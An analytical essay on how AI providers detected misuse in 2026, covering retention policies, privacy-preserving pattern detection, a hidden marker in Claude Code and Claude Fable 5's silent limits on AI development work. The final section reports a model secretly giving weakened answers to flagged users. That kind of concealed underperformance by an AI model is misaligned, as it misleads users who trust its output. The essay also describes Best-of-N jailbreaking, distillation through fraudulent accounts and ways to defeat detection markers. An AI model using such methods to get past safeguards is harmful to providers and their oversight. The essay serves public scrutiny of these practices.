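A bot check is little use on an API, because an API exists to let programs use an AI model, so the provider has to look for abuse in what customers ask the model to do. AI companies already ran classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on each request as it arrived. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both concluded that this was no longer enough and that they had to search for patterns across many requests. But some of their biggest customers had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering.

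### Why one request is not enough

A request to an AI model usually contains the conversation so far, so a classifier can check all of that, but not what the same customer asked yesterday or what somebody is asking through another account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student could ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in, though a security consultant might also ask both.

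Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that deletes each request after checking it can't see that the requests are part of a series.

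Stolen credentials are a third problem. A thief who uses a bank's access key is covered by the bank's contract terms, including zero retention, and his requests appear to come from the bank. The provider can notice him only by comparing his requests with what the bank normally sends. AI agents can also spread out an attack on their own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

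CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who argues that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it stores some information. He is right, so the dispute has been about who stores that information and who may read it.

### The distillation report

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described a large case of misuse spread over many accounts. It accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. By Anthropic's count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

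The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary developer could easily reach. The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's approximate example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers distilling Claude went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

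Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through metadata, the information about a request other than its text. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also consulted industry partners, some of whom had observed the same behaviour on their own platforms.

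Anthropic said much less about its detector. It uses "several classifiers and behavioral fingerprinting systems" to look for distillation in API traffic, including prompts designed to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning. A fingerprint here evidently describes a pattern of use rather than a device. Anthropic did not publish which patterns count, how similar two accounts must be before it links them, or how often it links the wrong ones.

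Anthropic has the usual security reason to withhold the patterns and the threshold, but not the error rate. Knowing that a detector is wrong about one account in 500, for example, doesn't help anyone evade it. The error rate matters because some honest customers resemble distillers. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive structure as signs of distillation, and an insurer that sorts claims with Claude would show both. The third sign, content that is especially valuable for training a model, should rule out the insurer but perhaps not a university team that builds small models for research. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so a customer flagged by mistake could come under suspicion at other services too.

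Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but it released only totals and conclusions, not the metadata, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also had an interest in the attributions, because it used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its claim that it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers still seems credible. A zero-retention contract would not necessarily protect other customers from such tracing, because it covers prompts and outputs. OpenAI, for example, treats account data and usage statistics as separate from the customer content that its zero retention protects.

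### The 30-day rule

Under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept every prompt and output from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to any model the company designates as a large enough step up in capability. The list had six entries after Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 joined it in November.

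The rule affected organisations with zero-retention contracts. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Even under the zero-retention contracts, Anthropic could already store inputs and outputs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers. Under the rule, it would keep all the text these organisations exchanged with a covered model, whether or not anything looked wrong.

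Automated systems search the stored text for harmful patterns. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read it. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open the conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

This was intrusive but not very covert. Anthropic gave notice of the monitoring and its purpose, and published the conditions under which a person may read a conversation. Customers had to switch storage on for each workspace that would use the new models, so no organisation could lose zero retention without somebody there agreeing to it. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using several companies' AI models, AWS rejects the request with an error if an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires storage.

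Customers who refused could keep using older models. Those who wanted to use Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock had to accept more than the 30-day retention rule. They also had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, and Amazon offered no other setting. Until then, data from every model on Bedrock had stayed inside Amazon's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

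### What businesses objected to

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since the regulation allows a supplier to hold data for a month if there is a legal basis and a proper contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately calls such storage "awkward to sign off".

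Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the practical objections, which were stronger. A company that adds a supplier with access to its data has to tell all its customers and update its contracts. Some of the text was privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and rules limit who may see those. The companies had trained and cleared their own staff to read them, but Anthropic's reviewers, however careful, were outsiders.

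In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would catch such attacks while keeping zero retention. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

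### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI set out the aims in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of the technical guide, adds how the storage works. For a customer with zero retention, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A classifier checks each interaction as it arrives, as before.
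2. If the classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must not delete them for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copy. If the customer also manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open them.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
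5. When they find one, OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and send OpenAI whatever it wants to disclose in an appeal.

The second step looks like the weak point. If the classifier refers only interactions that already look suspicious, an attack made of harmless-looking questions will reach the records only through the sample. If the sample takes 5% of interactions at random, it has about a one in four chance of catching at least two from an attack spread over 20. OpenAI can catch more of these attacks by having the classifier refer anything that touches on hacking, but it would then store more of what security staff ask for their work.

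OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, and its documentation now lists the system as a form of zero retention for approved customers, with two exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers and keep their text, encrypted, on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. It may also keep text that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. In both cases OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. That is more notice than a fraud or misuse team usually gives, and an attacker who received it could stop using the service. A further exception covers images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review whatever the contract says.

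### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its replacement at the start of September, with the release of Fable 5.1. Customers can opt into three parts separately: their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. With all three switched on, it works as follows:

1. Prompts and outputs go to storage in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copies after the transfer.
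2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed what their users intended.
3. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the case, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

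If a company uses Claude through Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, and the data stays within that company's systems, Pogorelec reports.

The system opened as a public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications, though it can withdraw this permission. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the interim terms on Bedrock run until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

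Customers outside the programme remain under the 30-day rule. With Fable 5.1, Amazon at least stopped requiring Bedrock customers to share their data with Anthropic. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement, says Amazon's own staff carry out the human review.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
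|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add its own | The customer |
| What the pattern check reads | All text from the last 30 days | Flagged and sampled interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who gets the flag | The provider | OpenAI (category and severity) and the customer (full alert) | The customer |
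| Who reads flagged text | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

### Who should get the flag

Anthropic's design works better when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen access key or a rogue employee, than when the customer is the culprit. If attackers got a front company into the programme, the flag would go to the attackers. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether Anthropic also learns of a flag. Anthropic mostly guards against this by choosing its customers. Companies apply through a form, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. The real-time classifiers also keep running for customers on the interim terms.

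OpenAI receives the flag, so it can act against a customer who is the culprit, but it sees only a label. Suppose a hospital laboratory studies a dangerous pathogen and the system flags a severe biological risk. Nobody at OpenAI can read the conversation and see that the work is legitimate. The laboratory can appeal, but the most obvious way to win is to hand over the text that the system was supposed to keep private. It would be better if an independent reviewer with medical clearance could read the text and send OpenAI only a verdict.

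Neither company has said how often its pattern check is wrong. Serious attacks are rare, so most flags will probably be false alarms. In both designs, someone who knows the business and can read the conversation can dismiss the false alarms. Gogia points out that this moves the investigating to the customer. A large bank has a team for it, but at a small company the alerts may go unread.

### What customers must take on trust

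Encryption keys give a customer less control than they seem to. They protect stored text from a curious employee of the provider or a thief who breaks into its systems. But the software that looks for patterns needs the unencrypted text, and the model needs every prompt unencrypted to answer it. A customer can withdraw its key to stop the software from opening stored records in future, but the customer can't see what the software did with the text while it had access.

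So customers have to believe that the provider keeps no other copy, that the signal contains only what the provider promised, and that later versions of the software will behave like the current one. Gogia considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but says it is hard to verify.

Hardware could replace some of this trust. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program is running there, and a customer can compare it with a version that an auditor has examined. Tetali says these mechanisms give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals and software updates among the open challenges.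 Somebody has to examine the program again after every update, and a misuse detector that can't change quickly will fall behind attackers.

### Who could bargain

Anthropic changed its 30-day retention rule less than three months after it took effect. Businesses could push back because Anthropic had announced the rule and they could switch to OpenAI. They could not have negotiated over the marker that Anthropic hid in Claude Code, its coding tool.

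The episode also tested Anthropic's claim that 30-day retention was essential. Anthropic made the claim in August, and by early September it had granted eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention. This is defensible because the customers were vetted and the arrangement was meant to be short. But Mokrosinska's warning against justifying secrecy by necessity alone also applies to data collection. The case for looking for patterns over time has held up, and both companies now do it, but the case for Anthropic holding the data itself did not hold up after a few months of complaints from banks.

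Those complaints came from powerful companies. Anthropic says it spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. One group it worked with is made up of security chiefs from banks such as Goldman Sachs and Citi. An endorsement in the announcement lists the questions they settled: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at it.

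A lawyer who works alone has the same questions about her clients' papers, but she had no part in these talks. If she pays for an ordinary subscription, Anthropic stores her conversations and offers her no alternative. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover its consumer plans either, including the paid ones. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a provider can vet a bank more easily than millions of subscribers, and giving every anonymous account a way to avoid storage would be reckless. It is harder to see why Anthropic should decide whether a small clinic qualifies for a protection that exists because of the kind of records the clinic holds.

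### What end users were told

Many people whose words reach these models have no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. Some type into a shop's support chatbot that runs on Claude. Others never use AI, but their bank pastes their complaint into a prompt to get a summary. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, for how long, and what it will do with it. The shop and the bank can look this up, but the person using the chatbot can't unless the shop tells her whose model it runs on.

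Providers mostly leave businesses to deal with end users. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests measures such as making sure that customers understand the permitted uses, and warning or suspending people who repeatedly break the rules. End users would then learn the rules and hear of any action against them, but the basic suggestions don't include telling them that a provider analyses what they type. Anthropic also invites businesses to send an ID with each request so that it can trace violations to one person. It asks them to hash the ID first, which turns it into a code that stays the same for each user without showing their name.

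Moving storage to the customer may leave end users less informed. Banks disliked the 30-day rule partly because they would have had to tell all their customers that another company held their data. If the text stays in the bank's existing cloud account, the bank may not have to tell its customers anything. Their data is probably safer there, but software still searches it for signs of misuse, and they are less likely to hear about it.

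Employees are in a different position, because flags about them now go to their employer. A worker who asked Claude how a piece of malware works, out of curiosity, might once have been flagged to a reviewer at Anthropic who had no reason to care who she was. Now the flag may go to her company's security team, which knows her name and can discipline her. That team can also ask her about it and learn that she meant no harm.

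Businesses could easily tell all these people. They could put a notice above a chatbot's text box that names the company whose model it uses and explains that software checks conversations for attacks. Employers could put the same notice in their staff handbooks. Attackers would learn nothing new, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already disclosed the monitoring.

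## The hidden marker in Claude Code

Anthropic told customers about its 30-day rule for API traffic but did not disclose the marker it had added to Claude Code in April 2026. Claude Code runs on developers' own computers, where it reads files, writes code and runs commands. With each request to the AI model, it sends a system prompt, a block of instructions and background facts that users normally don't see. For some developers, Claude Code changed the punctuation in the line giving the date to record which server their requests went to and whether their computer was set to Chinese time. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, calls this steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

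### How developers found it

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first reported the marker publicly at the end of June. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site citing Cybernews, he noticed that a Claude Code feature stopped working when he connected through a proxy, a server that relays requests. He took the program apart and found the marker by chance. Thereallo, a developer who had been inspecting the program for privacy reasons, published the relevant code on 30 June.

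Other people could check these findings because the code was on their own machines. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, compared published versions and found the marker in 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). Security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the behaviour in three versions from late June, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

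### How the marker worked

Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but users can enter a different server address. The marker depended on that setting:

1. If the user had set no custom address, or had entered Anthropic's own, Claude Code left the date line alone.
2. Otherwise it checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the two for mainland China.
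3. It compared the server's name with a list of 147 domains. These belonged to Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and to services that appeared to relay or resell access to Claude.
4. It searched the server's name for 11 keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI developers and their services, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.
5. It wrote the results into the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

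| Result of the check | Change to the date line |
|---|---|
| Chinese time zone | Slashes in the date instead of hyphens |
| Listed domain only | A curly apostrophe in "Today's" instead of a straight one |
| Keyword only | A near-identical character that some languages use as a letter |
| Listed domain and keyword | A small stroke that linguists use |

The apostrophe had four possible shapes and the date had two possible formats, so the line could carry eight different messages. A developer in Berlin who connected through a server at a DeepSeek address would have sent the third kind of apostrophe with ordinary hyphens. All eight versions look like a normal date to a person.

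Anthropic also obscured the two lists inside the program. It combined each character's code with the number 91 and wrote the result in base64, a way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone who studied the program could undo this, because the program contained the number, but searching it for "deepseek" would have found nothing.

The marked line went first to the custom server. Schmalbach did not record live traffic, and points out that Anthropic would see the marker only if that server passed on the whole prompt. A reseller usually would. It buys access to Claude and relays its customers' requests, so Anthropic sees the reseller's account and not the customers, but could use the marker to learn something about the customer's end of the connection. Anthropic probably put the marker in the prompt because a relay can drop an extra data field without much harm, but the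 model can't work without the prompt.

The marker recorded the answers to only three yes-or-no questions. But the code that Thereallo published puts the date in the same block as the user's email address, when Claude Code has one. Anthropic could therefore have linked a marker to a person, although nobody has shown that it did.

### Who could get a marker

Most users never got a marker, because they connected directly to Anthropic. That includes people in China who did so through a VPN. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) says the hidden code was there to track users' locations, but the code read the computer's time zone setting and did not look up anyone's IP address or position.

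Honest developers use custom addresses too. Thereallo mentions companies' internal gateways and research set-ups as well as resellers. A gateway is a server between a company's staff and the AI provider, which the company can use to track requests. Anthropic supports this arrangement, and its *LLM gateway protocol* specifies what operators' servers must pass on. A custom address alone was therefore not suspicious. The code partly allowed for this, since a company gateway in Europe with an unremarkable name produced the normal date line.

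Some legitimate users could still match by accident. The code searched for keywords anywhere in a server's name, so it would match a European firm that put "deepseek" in its gateway's name because it also offered staff DeepSeek's model. It would also match a university that named a server after minimax, a standard method in game theory. One of the 147 domain entries was "cn", which covered every address ending in .cn. How often the marker picked out the wrong people is unknown.

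### Small data, large breach of trust

Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that asks for trust. LegitMichel777 called it "a fundamental violation of user trust" and added that a program with full access to files and the command line could be abused for remote control or data theft. That danger comes from the access developers give to any coding agent, and the marker did not increase it. Thereallo's narrower complaint is more convincing. Most users can't check everything such a tool does, so they rely on the company's word, and a hidden signal makes "every other privacy claim harder to believe".

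Many users saw little cause for concern. On the most popular Reddit thread about the marker, 27% of votes were negative, according to Agentpedia, and the top comment pointed out that ordinary software collects far more. It does, but usually under a name that a user can look up. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) says that developers expect some telemetry, the usage data a program sends to its maker, but not a hidden channel.

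The strongest labels went beyond the evidence. The Washington Post (2026) wrote that Anthropic had deployed software "to spy on China-based customers". That phrase describes the purpose fairly well but suggests that the software collected much more data than three answers. Schmalbach would not call it proven spyware and proposed a more accurate name, "covert route fingerprinting".

### Anthropic's explanation

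Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on X on 30 June that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, The Decoder reports. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. The first public version with the marker dates from April, so he may have been referring to an earlier internal stage.

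Anthropic removed the code in version 2.1.197, which came out early on 1 July. According to Agentpedia, the release notes for that version do not mention the removal. A user who relied on Anthropic's release notes would not have learned that the marker had been added or removed.

The problem Shihipar described was real. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab into services known as "transfer stations". They keep prices low by using stolen credentials, substituting other models for Claude, and selling customers' prompts and outputs as training data. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, and all three names are on the keyword list.

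A bigger accusation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of drawing more than 28.8 million exchanges from Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The marker was in use throughout that period, so it did not prevent the largest distillation campaign Anthropic says it has found. It may have helped Anthropic discover the campaign, but Shihipar's reported statement contains no results from the experiment.

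Some of the resellers' customers were also victims. A developer who bought cheap access might get a different model and have her code sold as training data. Claude Code could recognise some of these services by name, so it could have warned her. The warning would also have alerted the reseller, but Anthropic could have protected these users and instead used the detection only to protect itself.

### The reaction in China

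Alibaba told its staff on 2 July that it had added Claude Code to a list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities" and would ban it from the office from 10 July. Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026), published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, quotes the notice. An Alibaba insider confirmed the ban to Caixin, a Chinese business magazine (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Staff were to use Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, instead, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

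Anthropic had in effect already banned Alibaba's employees from using Claude Code. Its rules exclude Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own, as ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) notes. Alibaba had other reasons to be hostile, since it sold a rival product and Anthropic's letter had just targeted it, but its concern may still have been sincere. A company whose programmers connect a foreign tool to its source code has good reason to worry when it finds a hidden signal in that tool, particularly when its own domain is on the list.

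On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database said the code could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. It advised people to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code. Anthropic called the mechanism an anti-abuse measure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Flags Alleged 'Security Backdoor' in Anthropic AI Coding Tool* (2026). Chow reports that Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code.

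The marker only sent information out, so "backdoor", which normally means a hidden way into a computer, is the wrong word for it. The warning was right that users had not consented. Anthropic's reply does not address that complaint, because the code could also mark authorised users in other countries.

Antiy, a Chinese security company, also examined Claude's web, mobile and desktop versions in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*. It discussed the affair alongside Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper, about AI models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. The link is loose, because Anthropic's programmers wrote the marker into ordinary software and the model had no part in producing it.

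### Did the marker have to be secret?

Both developers pointed out that anyone who knew how the marker worked could easily defeat it. Users control their server address and time zone settings, unlike their typing rhythm. The marker therefore worked only while it was secret, so Anthropic could fairly argue that announcing it would have been much the same as removing it.

Anthropic put the hidden marker in a program that ran on the computers of the people it wanted to catch. Resellers had the strongest reason to search that program for anything that might expose them, and the light scrambling would not have delayed a competent one for long. The public did not learn of the marker for 89 days, but a reseller who found it earlier would have kept quiet. Anthropic may therefore have spent part of that time marking only careless resellers and honest users.

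Thereallo suggested a separate, documented data field, with a public policy and release notes. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could block unsupported relays, or tell users that prompts may include information about their connection. Anthropic already does something similar. Its current gateway documentation describes an attribution block at the start of the system prompt, which contains the program's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Operators can read what the block is for and can usually turn it off if it causes technical problems.

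A documented field would probably have caught fewer resellers, because they could delete or falsify it. It would still have caught careless ones who forgot to, and requests without the field would stand out if every genuine copy of Claude Code sent it. But Anthropic could not have treated every missing field as suspicious, because its documentation lets gateways drop most of the extra data that comes with a request, and some proxies reject data they don't recognise. Anthropic would have had to rely more on evidence such as payment methods and the timing of requests, which it had already used to trace distillers. It keeps that evidence on its own servers, where resellers can't read the detection code.

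Anthropic could also have announced the check but kept the list of domains and the marker's location secret. It does admit in general terms that it looks for unauthorised access. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, its spokesperson Michael Aciman says it uses evolving detection systems, including identity verification. Nobody could guess from this that a program on their own computer was classifying their employer's server. With a more specific notice, they would have known, but people would also have looked for the marker and soon found it.

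The marker could therefore hardly have kept working if users had been given useful notice of it. Under Luban's version of Kant's test, it matters who would defeat the plan and why. Resellers who relay stolen access have no good grounds for defeating it, but a company that wants to know what a tool reveals about its internal network does have good grounds, and it would have objected for reasons unrelated to abuse.

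A short secret trial would have been easier to defend. Anthropic could have run the marker for a month, then published what it did and found, much as police can explain a raid afterwards. Shihipar called the marker an "experiment", which suggests something like this, but Anthropic disclosed it only after other people had. His explanation also weakens the case for the last part of the trial, because if stronger protections had already replaced the marker, Anthropic was still hiding something from users that it no longer needed.

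### Location as a sign of guilt

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, citing national security, so it has a reason to check where users are. The domain of the server they connect through is decent evidence, since someone using an internal Baidu server probably works for Baidu.

The time zone is weaker evidence. The code looked for the names of two time zones, so it ignored computers set to Singapore time, which is the same as Shanghai time. Staff at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore are barred from Claude, but their time zone would not have identified them. A Canadian who kept her laptop on Shanghai time to work with a supplier there would have matched if she connected through her company's gateway.

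Location is even weaker evidence of distillation. AsiaOne describes Claude Code as popular among programmers in China, and most of them presumably just want help with their code. Suppose that 100,000 people there connect through resellers and 500 of them are collecting answers to train a rival model. A marker for Chinese time would flag all 100,000, but only one in 200 of them would be a distiller. Anthropic could reply that all of them are breaking its rules by using the tool in China, and it could close their accounts for that, but it would need other evidence to accuse any one of them of stealing a model.

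Using location as a clue also casts suspicion on people who can do little about it. A visitor who scores badly because of an unusual browser can switch browsers, but most people can't move to another country. It is therefore more important for a company to have a second source of evidence before acting on a location flag.

Once the feature was gone, Anthropic could have explained what it had done with the markers, since resellers could no longer use the answer. It may have banned marked accounts, watched them more closely or only counted them. A developer whose company gateway matched by accident still cannot find out whether the match affected her.

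## Claude Fable 5's silent limits on AI development work

On 9 June 2026, three weeks before developers exposed the marker in Claude Code, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for risky requests. It announced that if a user seemed to be building a frontier language model, one of the most advanced kind, Fable 5 would deliberately give worse help, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The marker, by contrast, passed information to Anthropic without changing the answers developers got.

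### What the system card announced

Anthropic described the measure in section 1.5 of the model's system card, the document reporting its tests and safeguards. It rewrote the section two days later, but the original text survives in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher. The filter would look for requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training one model across many chips, and the design of machine learning chips.

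Anthropic listed some ways it could weaken the answer. It could modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns added to the numbers a model uses to represent text, and which can strengthen or weaken a trait in what it writes. Or it could train a small set of extra weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and switch them on only for flagged requests.

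Anthropic did not explain what a weakened answer would look like. It might be vague, leave out the best method or contain a mistake. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully", which suggests that it did not intend deliberate mistakes, but the blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, described a model that would "silently sabotage its own performance on purpose". Users could not tell which description was accurate, because Fable 5 would still answer and nothing would mark the answer as weakened.

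Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate does not show how often the filter is wrong. If 280 of those 300 requests came from people building frontier models, the filter would be very accurate. If only 100 requests in the million were of that kind, at least 200 of the 300 would be mistakes. Anthropic later wrote that a hidden filter could have "very few false positives", but gave no number.

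When Anthropic flagged a request involving hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, it sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and showed the user a notice. The table compares this visible method with the first version of the limits on AI development and with the version that replaced it.

| | Hacking, biology and distillation | AI development, first version | AI development, second version |
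|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| What a user of the app sees | A notice of the switch | Nothing | A notice of the switch |
| What a developer on the API gets by default | A refusal with a reason | An answer that looks normal | A refusal with a reason |

Some news reports mixed up Anthropic's safeguards. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) called the hidden measure an anti-distillation safeguard, but the distillation filter was visible from the start. The hidden filter looked for requests for help with AI development, whereas distillers want Claude's answers on any subject. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) said the silent version switched to a less capable model, but Anthropic had specifically ruled that out.

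### A public rule with invisible effects

The policy was public, but few people would have come across it. It was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's launch post listed only the other three areas and promised that users would "be informed whenever this occurs". The promise was true of those three areas, but anyone who read only the post would have concluded that Fable 5 never limited its help without telling them.

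Anthropic still gave more notice of these limits than it gave of the marker in Claude Code, or than LinkedIn gave of its scan. It published that the limits existed, why, roughly what they covered, and that they would be invisible. It hid only how they affected each user. That comes close to Dennis Thompson's second-order publicity.

The rule was too unclear for people to know whether it applied to them, though. Most visitors to a website that bans bots know whether they are allowed, but a researcher who studies how language models learn could not tell whether her work counted as frontier development. She could not find out from the outcomes of her own requests, either.

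Secretly weakening the model's answers could also do more harm than most websites' hidden actions. If a site puts a suspicious visitor's comment in a moderation queue, the visitor loses some time, but a researcher who mistakes a weakened answer for the model's best answer may drop a good idea or build an experiment on bad code.

### The case for a hidden filter

Anthropic had to defend both the restriction and its secrecy. It justified the restriction mainly on safety grounds, because it feared "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban mostly restrains people who care about honoring contracts.

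The best argument for the secrecy is that Anthropic could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and release the model sooner. People can probe a visible filter, so it has to be harder to evade, and that takes time to build. Anthropic made this argument in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reprints in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

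A visible filter is broader because the company adds a margin for error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this margin for the cybersecurity filter, which deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and allows only those that look clearly safe.

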